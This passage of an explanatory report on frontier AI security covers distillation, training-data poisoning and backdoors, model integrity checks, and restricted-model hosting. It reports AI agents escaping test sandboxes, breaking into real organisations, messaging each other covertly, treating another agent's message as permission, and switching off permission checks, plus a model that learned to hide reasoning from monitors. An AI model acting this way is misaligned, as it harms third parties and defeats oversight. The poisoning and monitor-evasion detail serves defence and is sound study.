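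Other defences focus on the customer. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that appear to belong to one organisation, and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. Copying is difficult to spot by checking accounts one by one. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day, sent through more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, which might look like a busy programmer using an automated tool.

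Anthropic has published no success rates for these measures, but some of its cases suggest how well they work:

- **Banning accounts.** After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.
- **Blocking attempts to extract reasoning.** One developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger attack.
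- **Refusing dangerous subjects.** Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

Zhipu's retreat is the best evidence that a defence worked, though it also shows that one developer's safeguards can send copiers to another developer. This supports the agencies' recommendation that companies share information about suspicious customers.

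Anthropic counts an attack as successful only if the copier obtains about 10,000 transcripts and they provide real uplift, meaning that they improve the copier's own model. Collecting that many transcripts is easy. At Alibaba's peak rate, it would take about five minutes if each transcript were a single exchange, and less than two hours if each contained 20. Uplift is harder to judge because it occurs in the copier's laboratory, so a developer has to estimate it by distilling its own model.

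The NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the data less useful for training. The Next Web objected that honest customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Suppose a provider has a million customers, including 1,000 copiers, and its detector catches 95% of copiers but wrongly flags 0.1% of honest customers. The provider would then give altered answers to 950 copiers and 999 honest customers. Asking suspected copiers to verify their identity is fairer, because an honest customer at least knows there is a problem and can correct it.

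### Ideas that fit in a conversation

A competitor may learn more from a developer's methods than from its model's answers. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights into techniques for the main training run, for refining a trained model, and for running it more cheaply or effectively. They cite research showing that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor who obtained a year's worth of insights could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power.

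An important insight can be very small. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Someone who had learned this idea before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

A ten-minute explanation contains about 1,500 words, or 9 kilobytes of text. A link limited to 10 megabits per second could carry it in less than a hundredth of a second, so no usable egress limit would stop it. The explanation may also never cross the network, because two people can talk in person.

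Six of the 44 attack routes in the study were not listed in RAND's earlier work on weights: drawing information out of employees in conversation, recruiting or questioning former employees, watching from outside the premises, watching from inside, reading someone's screen, and planting training data that makes a model reveal insights later. An attacker who photographs a whiteboard may capture a whole idea while getting little closer to stealing the weights.

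RAND proposes five insight security levels (ISLs), matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each builds on the corresponding level for weights:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private test versions of internal AI, monitoring of important devices |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for departing staff |
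| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with code words, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Encryption between compartments, soundproof rooms, strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Nobody in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only part of the information. Suppose 100 researchers all know a complete method, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking what they know in a year. The chance that the method leaks that year is 63%. If the developer instead splits the method into five parts, each known to 20 people, the chance that all five leak is about one in 5,000.

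That calculation depends on being able to split the method, which is possible for a long training procedure but not for an idea that takes two sentences to explain. The 20 experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that compartments were essential, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. Those from traditional cybersecurity were more doubtful about soundproofing and shielding than those from intelligence work. RAND doesn't say which insights deserve which level, but suggests that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

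Competitors can learn some ideas from the product itself, and no amount of vetting can prevent this. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before answering, competitors know that the approach works and can look for their own way to do it.

### Whether guarding the weights is still worthwhile

A sceptic would say that expensive protection for weights achieves little while these other routes are open, because a competitor will choose the cheapest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone steals a publicly sold model's weights and, independently, a 50% chance that someone distils a useful copy. The chance of at least one is 60%. Perfect security for the weights would lower it only to 50%, and the developer might reduce it more by spending the same money on detecting fake accounts.

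This argument is much weaker for a restricted model, which copiers can't easily query. Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. If the chance of successful distillation were 5% instead of 50%, perfect weight security would reduce the combined risk from 24% to 5%. An approved organisation could still misuse its access, but the developer knows who it is. If 200 organisations shared 100,000 answers a day equally, each would get 500, so one of them would need 20 days to collect 10,000, even if it used the model for nothing else.

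The figures also favour the sceptic's case because they are based on the assumption that a distilled copy is equal to the original. Stolen weights contain every ability the model has, including those its safeguards would stop it from demonstrating. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to build the model, so securing the weights also protects some of those techniques.

Strong weight security is therefore worthwhile for a restricted model even if distillation and leaks continue elsewhere. For a model on general sale, protection against criminals and insiders still makes sense, but defences against the most capable states may add little if a rival can distil most of the capabilities it wants.

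A restricted model that also has a public version falls between these cases. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic mainly mentions Opus in its account of Moonshot's campaign, so the agencies' claim needs more support. If the claim is right, and general reasoning carries over as Anthropic believes, competitors may be able to copy part of a restricted model's ability from its public version. The developer would then have to defend the public version against distillation as part of protecting the restricted one.

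## Keeping the model unaltered and inside its environment

Copying a model doesn't change the original, but an intruder who alters the model can make it fail or act against its users while it stays in service. Alteration is a breach of integrity rather than confidentiality, so defences against theft may not help against it, and vice versa. For example, a limit on outbound data could stretch the copying of a 2-terabyte model over 18 days, but it wouldn't delay an intruder who edits the file on the developer's own server.

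Altering a model can also do more harm than stealing it. A thief has to find a use for the copy, whereas an altered model may already have millions of users and access to their files. It may also help build its successors. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, so a version with a hidden fault could spread that fault through the company's software. Theft is worse in one respect, because nobody can recall stolen weights, whereas a developer that discovers an altered model can go back to a clean copy. The harm from alteration therefore depends largely on how quickly somebody notices it and whether the developer can tell which copy is clean.

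### Where an attacker can interfere

| Attack | What the attacker changes | How the developer repairs the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Documents from which the model learns | Remove the documents and repeat at least part of the training |
| Altered weights | The finished model or a checkpoint | Restore a clean copy |
| Compromised supplier | Software, firmware or a ready-made model that the developer installs | Replace the component and check everything it could reach |
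| Hostile instructions | Text that a running model reads | Remove the text and undo whatever the model did |

Altering a model's weights directly requires access to the developer's storage, but it gives an attacker the most control. The attacker could remove the model's refusals or briefly retrain it to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

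An attacker who can't reach the developer may be able to reach a supplier. Guo and Tomlinson cite NullBulge, a criminal group that planted malicious code in 2024 in software collections on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site for sharing programs. They also warn that malicious code in firmware can survive even if staff wipe the operating system and replace the hard drive. Some alterations are accidental. Defective chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, so a developer that finds unexpected numbers in its model's weights can't assume sabotage.

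Indirect prompt injection, which plants hostile instructions in material the model reads, does not change the model's weights. It works because a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the parts that carry authority. Guo and Tomlinson suggest filtering the model's inputs and outputs. But if a filter missed one hostile instruction in 100, and an attacker planted 300 that succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one getting through would be 95%.

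Limiting what the model may do is more dependable. An agent that can read a company's email but not send any cannot forward it to a stranger, whatever instructions it reads. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better permission systems for AI agents third among all AI security priorities. But people use agents because they can act, so each permission the developer removes makes agents less useful.

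### How few poisoned documents it takes

Researchers once assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the training data to poison a model. If that share were 0.1%, the attacker would need to plant 15 billion tokens in a training set of 15 trillion, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger followed by random text, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

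A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were vulnerable even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a piece of text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded, and the trigger raised the score by more than 200.

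Writing gibberish is a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training, and they didn't test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. The result is strong evidence that a poisoner doesn't need a fixed share of the data, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents could plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial model.

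The team also tested a more harmful attack at a later stage of training, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This attack would be harder to carry out, because developers usually prepare fine-tuning data privately.

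*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives post-training. The researchers poisoned only the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor survived. In the most effective version, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the trigger. In another version, the figure was 10.5%.

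Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and they almost never issued the command without the trigger. The main experiments used about 100 million tokens of poisoned data, far more than the earlier study. But about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly's 250 documents, were sometimes enough for the attack to work on the largest model.

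An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text planted in the comments on a web page would end up there. They worked on stored copies of pages, so they didn't disturb any real site. They multiplied the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that survived conversion to plain text, and the share of the resulting documents that passed a developer's quality filters:

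3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which the researchers consider feasible with automation. Some developers also have another model rewrite their training text. In the study, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly's team had used but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims, so subtle false claims may be harder to filter out than obvious attacks.

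The two 2026 studies had conflicting results on model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison. Graf and colleagues planted a bias towards one company over another, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The larger models kept less than 15% of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40%. The studies tested different behaviours and only small models, so neither trend is a safe guide to a model with a trillion parameters.

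### What signatures, records and rebuilding can prove

A developer can sign the fingerprint of a model's weights with a private key, much as a chip signs the fingerprint of its firmware during attestation. Each server checks the signature before loading the model and rejects an altered copy.

A valid signature proves that the model file is the one the key's owner signed, provided no intruder has stolen the key. It doesn't prove that the model was sound when it was signed. The check also happens before the weights enter the chip's memory, so it misses later changes. Inference verification, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with a known set of weights, can help to detect those changes.

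The server that checks the signature must itself be trustworthy. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that verifies the firmware before it runs. The firmware then verifies the operating system, which verifies the programs that load the model. If an intruder alters one of these layers, the layer below should detect the change.

Provenance records show where something came from and who has handled it. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to be able to trace data from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights. A developer could record the source and fingerprint of every dataset, every change made to it, and the training runs that used it. If investigators later found poisoned data in one source, they could identify the models trained on it. The record can't show that a source was honest, and someone who controls the record can falsify it.

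Reproducible builds let people check whether a program came from its published source code. Two independent teams turn the same code into a program and compare the results, which should match exactly. If they do, it is very unlikely that an intruder on one team's computer altered the program. The comparison doesn't reveal malicious instructions in the source code, because both teams would include them.

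Rebuilding a model is much harder than rebuilding a program. Repeating the whole training run would double the computation, and small rounding differences could keep the results from matching exactly even if nobody had tampered with the model. Repeating randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints would take less computation. If a run had 1,000 equal stretches, repeating ten would add 1%. This would have about a 40% chance of catching an intruder who had tampered with 50 stretches, but only a 1% chance of catching one who had tampered with a single stretch. The checker would also have to tolerate rounding differences, so a small enough change could be mistaken for one.

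A model poisoned through its training data could pass all of these checks. Its signature would be valid, its records could be complete, and anyone who repeated the training would reproduce the backdoor. Signatures and rebuilding protect a model from changes the developer didn't make, but they can't correct what it learned from bad data. The developer also has to screen the data and look for hidden behaviour in the finished model. Hu's results suggest that ordinary tests of ability are a poor way to find such behaviour.

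### Why the walls must also face inward

Developers usually let agents run programs inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes can't affect anything outside. The sandbox has to contain a model that tries to escape, even if nobody intended it to try. In cybersecurity tests, staff tell an agent to break into a target, and they often switch off the safeguards that restrict the public version to measure everything the model can do. A very capable model then looks for weaknesses with few restrictions, over thousands of runs.

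In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and then let staff use it again. Transformer noted that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident. Three larger cases followed within about two weeks.

#### OpenAI: a barrier with unknown flaws

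OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests. The agents ran in a sandbox with no internet access except through an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had tested this barrier, but the service contained flaws that nobody knew about. The agents found them, reached the internet and looked for the answers to their test. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although they were meant to work separately.

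OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In early July, heavy use by the agents brought the service down. Security staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but those leading the response didn't understand what the agents had been doing. The break-in followed within days. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an intruder, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

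OpenAI had a system that monitors a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls in ordinary ChatGPT could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI made both measurements afterwards, on an incident it had already studied closely, so they probably overstate how well the same safeguards would handle something new.

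The company now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It is rebuilding its networks so that breaking into one service doesn't open a path to the internet. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the missed warnings in May and June and the week after 13 July, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The public has mainly the company's account of those events.

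#### Anthropic: a barrier that was never there

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests ran in an environment provided by Irregular, an AI security company. Anthropic believed this environment had no internet connection and told Claude so, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left it connected.

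Claude therefore had no barrier to break through, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The earliest incident dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't detected the intrusions either. In one run, software that Claude had published for the exercise ran on 15 computers belonging to people outside the test.

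The three models behaved differently when they came across evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged by this, but three models in three different situations are too few to establish a trend.

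Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both, and described the models as willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

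It has since added a program that blocks attempts to escape, ends the test and alerts a person. It also asks its partners to verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to give the model clear limits, worded as instructions such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim such as "you do not have internet access" may turn out to be false.

#### The UK AI Security Institute: a door left open on purpose

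Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of seven models, in which agents had to solve cybersecurity challenges, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the tests depended on them keeping to their assigned targets. In ten tests they didn't, and the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

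The most serious of these actions was an agent's attempt to add harmful code to open-source software, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes in *Incident Report* (2026), says the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs a connection, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its assigned targets.

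Agents took unauthorised action in 8% of the institute's runs, but in only about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. The two rates aren't comparable, because the institute gave every agent a network connection, while Anthropic was searching for runs in which Claude had found one. The institute's figure is the better guide to what may happen when a capable model without safeguards has an open network and a difficult task.

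### Whether one set of defences is enough

Anthropic now plans for its own models hacking out of its systems as well as for thieves breaking in. It had already begun a company-wide security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Among other changes, it gave fewer people and programs standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Such measures work whether a person or a model is misusing the system. Other defences are less interchangeable:

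| Defence | Against a human attacker | Against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking outgoing connections | Closes most network routes for stolen weights | Closes most routes to other people's systems |
| Limiting who can reach the weights | Leaves fewer passwords to steal | Leaves fewer passwords for an agent to find |
| Logging activity | Reveals unusual access and transfers | Reveals unusual actions, and can include the model's reasoning |
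| Egress limits | Delay the theft of a large file | Delay a model copying itself, but not an attack that needs only short commands |
| Confidential computing | Stops a machine's operator from reading the weights | Doesn't restrict what the model does |
| Signed software | Keeps out code the developer hasn't approved | Doesn't help if staff approve harmful code that the model wrote |
| Vetting and criminal penalties | Exclude or deter some people | Have no direct equivalent |

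Even the defences that serve both purposes work only where the developer applies them. Anthropic says weak internal security didn't contribute to its three incidents, because they occurred in another company's environment. A developer concerned mainly with theft will concentrate on the machines that hold its weights, but an agent may also be able to attack somebody else from a test sandbox that holds nothing worth stealing.

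Gekker and colleagues' experts gave fifth place for cost-effectiveness to the study of attacks by AI models on the systems that host them. Gekker and some of the agenda's other authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and ran the environment in Anthropic's case. They disclosed that they could benefit from the agenda's recommendations, but the events of July support this one.

Requiring two approvals is a good defence against a bribed engineer, because his colleague may be honest. It works less well if both reviewers are AI models. If each reviewer missed 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the figure could stay near 10%. The copies might also cooperate. In July, one OpenAI agent hesitated over whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems,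 then treated another agent's message as permission. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from anyone without authority, which should also help them resist hostile text on web pages.

A developer can change a model's behaviour in ways that it can't change a human spy's. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in included 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI and Anthropic now want models to stop when a task is impossible, and Anthropic asks testers to confirm beforehand that every task has a solution. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the company's released models behaved much better. This suggests that fixing flawed training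 exercises improves security, although it wouldn't stop an outside attacker.

Developers can also read a model's reasoning, which no security team can do with an employee. They could lose this advantage if training rewards or punishes the reasoning itself, because the model may learn to leave out whatever would get it caught. Anthropic tries to avoid training on reasoning in this way but found that it had done so by accident in some of its training.

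The two aims can also conflict. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic plans to build central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and have AI search them for sabotage by people or models. But the best way to protect algorithmic insights is to divide them so that no one person can see everything. A complete record would put them all in one place, where a spy, or a model with permission to search it, could find them. The developer would have to guard that record almost as closely as the weights.

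## What a restricted model requires that an ordinary one does not

When a thief copies an ordinary closed model, the developer mainly loses money. The loss grows with the number of rivals who get the copy and how well they use it. A developer that withholds a model because it considers it dangerous wants to keep it from everyone outside a chosen group, so a single copy posted online defeats the purpose.

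A secret theft does less damage at first. If a state steals a restricted model and keeps it to itself, criminals still don't have it. But that state may be one of the users the developer most wanted to exclude, and the developer can't control how well the thief guards the copy. The developer therefore has to keep the chance of any leak low for as long as the restriction lasts.

The table lists what a model would therefore need under each arrangement, which may be more than its developer does. The last two rows rest on the assumption that wide access to the model would be dangerous.

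| Arrangement | Attacker to stop | Hosts | People with access | Monitoring | Plan after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who tampers with the published file | Unlimited | Everyone | None after download | None needed, since anyone may have a copy |
| Closed, sold to all | Criminals and insiders | As many as demand requires | Any customer may use it, few staff can copy it | Samples of traffic, signs of misuse | Find the route, limit the commercial loss |
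| Limited to approved users | States as well | As few as possible | Named people at vetted organisations | Every request and every movement of weights | Warn defenders and give more of them access |
| Internal only | States, and the model itself | One or two sites | Named staff and their AI agents | Every request, including those from agents | The same, after telling outsiders that the model exists |

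States appear only in the lower rows because a state that wants the abilities of a public model can often distil them or wait a few months for an open equivalent. There are fewer alternatives to stealing a restricted model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its second risk report that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. A developer of a restricted model should therefore aim for SL4 or SL5, while SL3 may be enough for an ordinary model.

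Restricted models are easier to monitor because they have fewer users. Anthropic's automated monitors read only 0.2% of one category of its internal traffic, and ai.rud.is says Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents occurred in that category. At that rate, if someone sends 100 requests, the chance that a monitor reads at least one is only 18%. Reading all 100,000 answers that a small service produces in a day takes no more work than reading 0.2% of 50 million.

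Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but staff and agents still can. The same risk report describes an employee whose AI use nobody logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led that agent to start others with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered them only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

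### How the risk grows with each copy

A host here means a site or company that runs the weights. If each host has the same yearly chance *p* of losing them, and the hosts are independent, then for *n* hosts:

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With an assumed yearly chance of 2% per host, the results are:

| Hosts | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
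| 3 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 87% |

A developer with 20 hosts would have to cut the yearly risk at each to about 0.3% to be as safe as a developer with three. Longer restrictions are also harder to maintain, so withholding a model's cyber skills for six months is much easier than withholding dangerous biological skills for five years.

Real hosts aren't independent, because they often use the same software, suppliers and chips. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that one partner built all four of the Anthropic cybersecurity tests that reached the open internet. If all hosts always failed together, 20 hosts would be no riskier than one, and the yearly risk would be 2% instead of 33%, but using fewer hosts would no longer reduce it.

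Other links between organisations make the simple calculation too optimistic, because one break-in can make another easier. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool, and used it to get into Mercor, a company that recruits people to rate AI answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, information from that breach helped a different group gain access to Mythos Preview.

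Hosts also differ in security, and attackers can choose the weakest. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its attack surface to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security. If two hosts each had a 1% yearly chance of a leak and a third had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 12%. Eliminating the risk at the first two would lower that only to 10%, so the developer should improve or drop the third.

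Every outside host also adds its own administrators and technicians to the people with access. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about the company's responsible scaling policy, argues that people at cloud companies such as Amazon and Google should be counted as potential attackers. They might be able to steal weights without help from a state or a new zero-day. Confidential computing reduces this risk, but the host's staff still have physical access to the machines.

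### One set of weights behind two products

Claude Fable 5 is on general sale and Claude Mythos 5 is restricted, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". The launch announcement describes Mythos 5 as the same model with safeguards lifted in some areas.

The main difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that examine what people ask Fable 5. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5.

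A thief who copied the weights from a Fable 5 server would therefore have the weights of Mythos 5, without the classifiers. Restricting Mythos 5 limits who may send it requests, but its weights are on every server that runs either product. If Mythos 5 needed three hosts and Fable 5 needed 20, the yearly risk to the restricted weights would be the 33% in the example above, rather than 5.9%, so servers for the public version need the same protection as those for the restricted one.

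Anthropic also acknowledges the danger in the system card, saying that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The company kept its existing ASL-3 security for the launch and said stronger protections were under development. It did not think such states were prioritising an attempt, or that the risk of access was higher than for other models on the market. The admission is good evidence because it was against the company's commercial interest. Its judgement about states' priorities is harder for outsiders to check.

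A developer could sell a public model with different weights that lacks the dangerous ability, and keep the restricted weights on a few machines, perhaps in an isolated data centre. But it would have to build and maintain two models, and the public would probably get a weaker one. Selling the same model behind classifiers gives the public more of its benefits, but exposes the restricted weights in many more places. That choice is reasonable only if the developer can protect all those places, or if the ability is dangerous for only a short time.

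### Unauthorised use without theft

People can also use a restricted model without taking its weights. They might steal a password, borrow an approved account or use prompts that bypass the public version's safeguards. Their access lasts only until the developer cuts it off.

The best-documented case involved Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip and confirmed that a few contractors had been using models that were not part of their work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, companies whose staff write and rate examples for training AI. They had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use an online service.

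The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks.

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private group on Discord, a chat service, were using Mythos Preview regularly. The Next Web noted that they gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) said the group got access on the day Anthropic announced the model and did not use it for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) added that one member was a third-party contractor. Tom's Hardware said the group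 guessed where the model was online from the names Anthropic gave earlier models, and tried to avoid attention by asking it for simple things such as websites.

This was probably the same incident, because the dates and the route through a vendor match. One description of the method involves an API key and the other a guessed location, but the group may have needed both.

Anthropic's quick response is less reassuring given that the exposure lasted two weeks. Responding instantly instead of in 90 minutes would have shortened it by less than half a per cent, while discovering it after two days would have shortened it by about 86%. The company learned of the problem from an outsider, not from its own monitoring. If the intruders had instead controlled a server that held the weights and had a 10 Mbit/s egress limit, they could have copied out 1.5 terabytes in two weeks, which is 12 times the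 size of a trillion-parameter model compressed to 125 gigabytes.

The case also shows that a list of approved partners may reveal little about who can reach a model. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had used Anthropic's human-feedback platforms over 11 months with the biology classifiers switched off. Not all of them had access to Mythos Preview. Their employers, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them, and Anthropic later admitted that a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. RAND thought that only states had a reasonable chance of planting a candidate at an average technology company, but a vendor that hires thousands of people is an easier target.

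The setting that switched off the classifiers had also stopped the platforms from recording suspicious requests, so the absence of alerts was no evidence against misuse. Anthropic could check for misuse later only because the transcripts still existed. It had another model search the roughly 133 million exchanges, and that model flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

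Unauthorised users may also get past the public version's safeguards. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards that works on many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos models in its reports of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, though these cover only activity the company detected.

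### Conditions for partners and evaluators

Some unauthorised use is almost unavoidable once a model has many approved users. If 200 organisations each had ten users, and every account had a 1% chance of being compromised each year, the developer should expect about 20 compromised accounts annually. It can aim to prevent any theft of the weights, but it needs to plan for compromised accounts by limiting what each account can do and detecting misuse quickly.

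Anthropic therefore attaches conditions to access. It keeps data from Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. The company says it doesn't train models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after that period in almost all cases. It keeps the data because an attacker can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had caught several attacks made through compromised accounts or keys only by comparing many requests over time.

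Data retention is hard to accept for a bank or hospital with strict privacy rules. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automatic monitoring with zero data retention. This gives customers more privacy, but investigators can't search old conversations. For a restricted model, a short retention period is a safer default than none.

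A developer can also approve users for one dangerous subject but not others. Under a plan Anthropic announced in June, selected biology researchers would use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. Someone who stole a researcher's password would get only some of the restricted abilities. Anthropic also said it would consult the US government as it expanded access to Mythos 5.

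Outside evaluators need more dangerous access than most partners do. They sometimes test a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or one without its cyber safeguards, as in the Anthropic tests that led to real break-ins in 2026. An evaluator's sandbox therefore needs at least as much protection as a partner's systems, even if it's used for only a few days.

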